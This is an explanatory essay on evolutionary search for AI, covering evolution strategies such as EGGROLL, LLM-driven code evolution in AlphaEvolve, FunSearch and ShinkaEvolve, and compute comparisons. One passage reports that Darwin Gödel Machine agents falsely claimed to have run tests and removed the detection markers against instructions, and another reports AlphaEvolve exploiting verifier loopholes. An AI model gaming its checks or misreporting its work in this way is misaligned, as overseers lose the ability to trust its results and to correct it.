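Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL for fine-tuning. A model with 14 billion weights improved from 13% to 30% on a 2024 mathematics competition after 12 hours on 32 GPUs. On a smaller model, reinforcement learning and EGGROLL with 2,048 copies both raised the average score over five mathematics tests from 28.0% to 41.4%.

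### Adjusting a trained network or evolving a new one

In all these fine-tuning experiments, gradient descent had already done most of the training. Alibaba trained its Qwen 2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At six operations per weight per token, training the model with 7.6 billion weights took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. A fine-tuning run of 500 generations that tested 30 copies per generation on 200 questions each, with 500 tokens per answer, would process 1.5 billion tokens and take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The original training took roughly 36,000 times as much computation.

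The trained model also gives the search something to select. Even Qwen 0.5B solved one Countdown problem in 1,000 before fine-tuning. Random networks would print gibberish and all score zero, so the search would face the bootstrap problem. The earlier training may also have produced the flat directions that make 30 copies sufficient. Fine-tuning therefore shows that evolutionary search can improve a capable network with little computation, but it is poor evidence of how much computation it would take to evolve one from random weights.

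Sarkar and colleagues tested this harder case on a small scale. They evolved a language model with about 4.9 million weights, starting from random values and scoring it on how well it predicted the next character of text. Because evolution doesn't need gradients, they could build the model entirely from eight-bit whole numbers. They tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576 copies and found that large ones were essential. The formula for noise suggests why, since the useless movement would be about 1,600 times the useful movement with two copies, but only about twice as large with 1,048,576.

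With the largest population, the model's error fell to 3.40 bits per character. A network of a different design but the same depth and width, trained by gradient descent on the same amount of text per step, reached 3.58 bits. The evolutionary run used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. For each update to the weights of this very small network, a million copies each read 100 characters, which takes about 10^15 operations.

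This result is less favourable to evolution than the two error figures suggest. The comparison used plain gradient descent, but developers normally train such networks with refined versions like Adam, which tend to do much better. Neither model learned much, either. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that predicting English from only the previous character gives an error of about 3.3 bits per character when the text has just 26 letters and a space. The researchers' text was harder to predict because it also had digits, capitals and punctuation, but large language models get below one bit per character on ordinary text.

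*EA4LLM* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) claims to train much larger models from scratch. It reports that an evolution strategy with 30 copies steadily reduced the error of models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and that models with four billion weights or more needed less than a quarter of the memory that gradient descent would. But it doesn't compare the error with what gradient descent would have reached, and its description of the algorithm lists already trained weights as the input. A falling error also doesn't show that a model has become good at anything. Until someone repeats the experiment with a clear starting point and a comparison with gradient descent, the small model is better evidence.

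Starting from random weights, evolution has produced networks with up to a few million weights that play Atari games, control simulated robots or predict text poorly. How much computation a larger network would need depends mostly on whether the population has to grow with it. If evolution always needed 180 times as much computation as gradient descent, a model that takes as much computation to train as GPT-4 did would need about 4 × 10^27 FLOP to evolve, which the Microsoft site in Wisconsin could supply in about three weeks. If the factor of 180 grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would need about 7 × 10^32 FLOP, or 12,000 years at the same site. Neither figure is a forecast, because the factor comes from one tiny model and a weak comparison, and both calculations assume that the search can learn from existing human-written text.

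## Language models as the source of variation

Most random changes to ordinary computer code stop it from running, which is why Ray gave Tierra a special language. Researchers can now evolve ordinary code by replacing random mutation with a language model, which reads some of the better programs found so far and writes an altered version. The search then tests and selects programs as before.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used this method to evolve single Python functions of up to 20 lines. In eight dimensions, it found a cap set (a collection of grid points with no three in a line) with 512 points, when the largest known had 496. FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), can evolve hundreds of lines of code at once.

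### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what a user has to supply: a working program, which may be very crude, with markers around the parts that may change, and a function that runs any version of it and returns a score. The user can also add advice or research papers. AlphaEvolve then repeats this cycle:

1. It picks a parent program from its database, along with a few other good programs for inspiration.
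2. It puts these programs, their scores and the user's instructions into a prompt.
3. A language model replies with edits. Each edit gives a passage of the parent's code and the text that should replace it.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program on the user's tests. Easy tests can come first, so that bad programs never reach the expensive ones.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores. The database keeps good programs of different kinds, much as MAP-Elites does.

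In one example, the parent program trains a network to recognise images. The language model enlarges the network, adds a standard protection against overfitting, and edits all the lines these changes affect. Random mutation would have to make those edits by chance, and any one of them alone might break the program. A language model can therefore cross some valleys in the fitness landscape in one step, provided it can identify which changes need to be made together.

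The program can either be the solution or generate it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of joining 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four. There are 2^1225 ways to draw the lines, but a short program can generate the best one. Searching among short programs favours solutions with a regular structure, as indirect encodings do for neural networks.

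For most problems, though, they evolved programs that search for a solution. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution found so far. One reply from the language model can thus lead to millions of trials that each take little compute.

### What AlphaEvolve found

Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications by the usual method and 49 by a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Applying the method repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix increases the saving. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, five rounds take 48^5 multiplications instead of 49^5, or about 10% fewer. The program that found this method used gradient descent and evolved from the initial program through 15 mutations.

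AlphaEvolve also improved the way Google assigns jobs to the machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job even if most of its processors are idle. The evolved rule gives each suitable machine a score and sends the job to the one with the highest:

score = −(C + M + M/C + C/M)

C is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would use, and M is the share of its free memory. If a job would use half of both, the score is −3. If it would use half the processors but only an eighth of the memory, the score is −4.9, because the job would leave a lot of memory with few processors to use it. After testing the rule on recent workloads not used in the search, Google introduced it everywhere. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average.

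Another evolved program made a key operation in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster on average, which cut their total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to write its edits, so it slightly sped up the training of its own source of variation.

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. The researchers also report the failures and the problems they tried only briefly, so their results are a better guide to what the method can do than a list of records would be. Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours. For one easy problem, beating the published record cost as little as a few dollars in language-model fees.

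### Evaluations per discovery

Published counts of evaluations are hard to compare, because many papers describe only their best run. The number needed for a discovery also depends on how often a run succeeds:

evaluations per discovery = evaluations per run / share of runs that succeed

*Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that FunSearch found its record result in 4 of 140 runs. That is one success per 35 runs, or about 35 million evaluations per success if each run tested a million programs.

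Many later systems have tried the same problem of fitting 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. ShinkaEvolve, a 2025 system from Sakana AI, was designed to need few evaluations. ThetaEvolve, from the same year, also trains the language model during the search. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) keeps only the best program so far and repeatedly prompts a model to improve it.

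| System | Programs tested | Sum of radii for 26 circles |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | typically millions | not reported |
| AlphaEvolve | typically thousands | 2.63586 |
| ShinkaEvolve | about 150 | 2.63598 |
| ThetaEvolve | 204,800 in one run | 2.635983077 |
| Hill Sampling | 7,168 | 2.635983085 |

Beck and colleagues claim a record less than a hundred-millionth above ThetaEvolve's. ShinkaEvolve nearly matched ThetaEvolve's result with less than a thousandth of the evaluations, but its prompt included the best known result, advice on where to place the circles and the name of a suitable software tool. In Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt but in only one of three with minimal hints. Three runs are too few to measure the difference precisely, but part of the apparent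 efficiency came from the person who wrote the prompt.

The table also leaves out the trials that each program makes. In its work on mathematics, AlphaEvolve gave some programs 1,000 seconds each. A thousand such programs would take 12 days to run on one processor, and if each tried a million solutions, together they would try a billion.

### Evolving a coding agent

Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. Its candidates are coding agents, programs that let a language model read files, edit code and run tests. Only the code around the model evolves.

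The system keeps an archive of agents. It picks a parent at random, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. A language model studies the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests an improvement, which the parent then makes to its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Keeping these lower-scoring agents helped, because some ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their own parents, and a search that kept only the current best would have discarded them.

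After 80 steps, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in published software. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better tools for viewing and editing files. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 per new agent, so a search with few candidates can still be expensive when each one must attempt many long tasks.

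The Darwin Gödel Machine also produced an agent that cheated the scoring. Some of its agents claimed to have run tests when they hadn't, and wrote false records of the results. The researchers tried to evolve this fault away with a score that used special markers in an agent's records to detect invented tool results. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that printed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The checker could then no longer detect invented results, but the agent was still producing them.

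### Goals that a program can score

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve also found loopholes, sometimes by exploiting approximations in the verifier, the program that checks and scores solutions. For example, a verifier checking that a function is positive can test only finitely many points, perhaps 1,000, and a candidate function can dip below zero between them. When cheap language models helped with the scoring, AlphaEvolve exploited their mistakes too.

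A correct verifier can still give the search too little guidance. In one problem, the aim was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. A count of touching pairs would not change when two cylinders moved closer together without touching. A score based on the distances between cylinders led to faster and more successful searches because it improved gradually as they moved closer.

Noisy scores cause a different problem. Gideoni and colleagues compared several methods for designing agents to answer competition mathematics questions, scoring each design on about 100 answers. Some designs won largely by luck, and the winners scored more than ten percentage points lower on new questions, whereas the score from taking the most common of several answers dropped by only about five. Retesting the best fifth of designs on more questions allowed even simple random sampling to find one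 that did about as well as taking the most common of ten answers.

All this assumes that a program can score the candidates. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can't be used for tasks that require experiments by hand. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* asks users for working code and measures of its quality. This requirement excludes most questions about whether a policy is wise or a theory is illuminating, and it excludes general intelligence itself. A programmer could score candidates on a battery of tests, but would then face the difficulties of choosing the tests.

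Writing the scorer can also be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues needed only hours to set up a typical problem, but they mostly chose problems that mathematicians had already expressed as a number to maximise or minimise.

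A language model can extend the method by judging qualities that are hard to define, such as the simplicity of a program. AlphaEvolve can already do this, with the same risks as any other use of a language model as a judge.

In *Position*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) have a language model write some of the tests. Their system, A-Evolve, analyzes an agent's failures, identifies a likely cause, and writes a new tool or set of instructions along with tests for it. It keeps the change only if the tests pass, and a person can also review it. Removing this check reduced performance more than removing any other part of the system.

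This extends the method to faults nobody anticipated when writing the original tests. But Lin and colleagues measured success on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps where programs check the results, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works when the final goal has no scorer.

### Repeated sampling at the same price

Novikov and colleagues tested whether selection is needed when a language model writes the programs, since a researcher could instead ask the model for many separate solutions and keep the best. They gave the model the same initial program every time. With equal computation, the results were clearly worse than AlphaEvolve's, both for matrix multiplication and for packing spheres.

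Gideoni and colleagues found much less difference between repeated sampling and ShinkaEvolve. They gave each method $20 per problem, the same family of models and the same minimal hints. They also tried sequential sampling, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, without favouring those with high scores. On nine mathematical problems, repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and sequential sampling did so on six. These are some of the results:

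| Problem | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher) | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |

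ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so some of these differences may be due to chance. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, and none of the other methods came close to its result for spheres with $20.

How a researcher states the problem can matter more than the search method. On another of the nine problems, AlphaEvolve and the three other methods all lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues changed the formulation to cover a wider class of functions, repeated sampling, sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve all reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

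Two other comparisons from 2026 are more favourable to selection. Beck and colleagues compared Hill Sampling with repeated sampling, using the same number of model replies for each. On circle packing, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the best scores. On sums and differences of sets, the two methods did not differ significantly. On Erdős' problem, repeated sampling did well on average, but none of its three runs matched the best run of Hill Sampling.

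Hill Sampling is a very simple evolutionary search. It resembles the search with one parent on strings of 100 bits, with a language model in place of random bit flips. So these results support the use of selection, but they don't show that an archive, crossover or special measures to maintain variety are needed. Beck and colleagues also tried adjusting the model's weights with evolution strategies during the search. This often raised the average score but lowered the best score, which is the only one that matters for a discovery.

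Xing and colleagues divided a fixed number of replies among different numbers of generations. With 128 replies, selection over several generations scored up to about 0.12 higher than taking the best reply from a single generation, on a scale where 1 is the best published result. The comparison slightly favours selection, because they tried several ways of dividing the replies and reported the best. In a stricter test, the advantage held on one problem, but on circle packing there was no clear point at which it began.

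They also found that a search that always edits its current best program can get stuck. With identical settings, some runs on two of the three problems stopped improving at low scores. Dividing 512 replies among ten separate runs, with more going to promising runs, raised the average score on one problem from 0.68 to 0.87, though with a large margin of error.

Repeated sampling is therefore a serious alternative to selection when a model can write a good solution in one attempt. Selection helps more when a solution needs several successive improvements, but these experiments give little reason to think that selection has to be complicated.

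### More steps and larger models

On all three of their problems, Xing and colleagues found that scores rose smoothly with computation, but with diminishing returns. They fitted this formula to the results:

log(1 − V) = β + a log T + b log N + c log T × log N

V is the score, so 1 − V is the remaining gap to the best published result. T is the number of generations, and N is the number of programs in each. β, a, b and c are constants that depend on the problem and the model. For circle packing with a model of eight billion weights, a was −0.60. If each generation has only one program, doubling the number of generations closes about a third of the gap, and closing nine tenths takes about 46 times as many generations. On another problem, where a was −0.36, closing nine tenths of the gap takes about 570 times as many. Xing and colleagues call the formula a description of their results, not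 a law, so it may not apply to other problems.

Larger models did better with the same number of replies, but each reply took more computation. When Xing and colleagues compared models at equal computation, much of the advantage disappeared. On one problem, models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights followed nearly the same curve. But a model has to be good enough to produce some valid solutions for the search to build on. On the hardest problem, two published search methods using a Llama model with eight billion weights produced no valid solutions in 512 replies. This is another case of the bootstrap problem, which a better way of selecting programs can't solve.

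Georgiev and colleagues found a similar trade-off with commercial models. On an easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many replies as one that cost 15 to 30 times as much, so it reached the same result for roughly a tenth of the price. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions. Mixing in a cheaper model sometimes worked better than using only the best ones, perhaps because it added variety.

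The success rate of A-Evolve's agent also rose throughout as Lin and colleagues increased the number of steps from one to twelve, each using a batch of ten task attempts. It rose too when a larger model proposed the changes, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, while the agent itself always used Haiku. Smaller models more often misidentified the cause of a failure and wrote fixes that didn't pass the tests.

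In the main experiment, A-Evolve doubled the share of tasks that an agent using Haiku completed, from 32% to 64%. An agent using Sonnet 4.5 improved only from 86% to 90%, a gain of two tasks out of 50. Lin and colleagues propose that the best achievable performance always increases with the computation spent on evolution. Twelve steps on one benchmark can't establish that, and the share of tasks completed can't rise above 100%.

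### Knowledge from human text

Even where selection clearly helps, these results are weak evidence about blind evolution, because the language model has learned from human text how programs work and which methods suit which problems. Xing and colleagues found that their models eventually used a standard optimisation tool for circle packing without a hint in the prompt. People had already written the tool, and the models' training data presumably included text about it.

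A little extra knowledge can also make a large difference. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for the smallest Nikodym set, a type of collection of points in a grid with q points on each side. At first, its sets left out on the order of q log q of the q² points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about q^1.5 points, without explaining how to build one, and it eventually found several. For q = 10,201, these sets leave out roughly a million points instead of about 100,000, ignoring constant factors.

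These systems can still produce results that their training text did not contain, such as the 48-multiplication method. Selection is important here because it discards the model's many bad ideas and builds on the few good ones. But Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding solutions that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to work out. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

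To compare the method with a search that starts from nothing, we also have to count the computation used to train the model. In the experiments of Xing and colleagues, a simple search with Qwen3 8B reliably reached 99% of the best published circle-packing score after 359 replies, which took about 4 × 10^17 FLOP. The search needed only a few hundred evaluations because of what the model had already learned in training. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model of this size, more than four million times as much as the search. Someone who only wants to pack circles can ignore the training, because the model already exists and its training also serves millions of other users.

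Turing wanted an intelligent experimenter to suggest changes that would improve on random mutation. Language models now do some of this work for programs, reducing the number of evaluations from millions to thousands or fewer. This supports his hope, but it gives no estimate of how many evaluations a search would need if neither a person nor a machine could suggest which changes to try.
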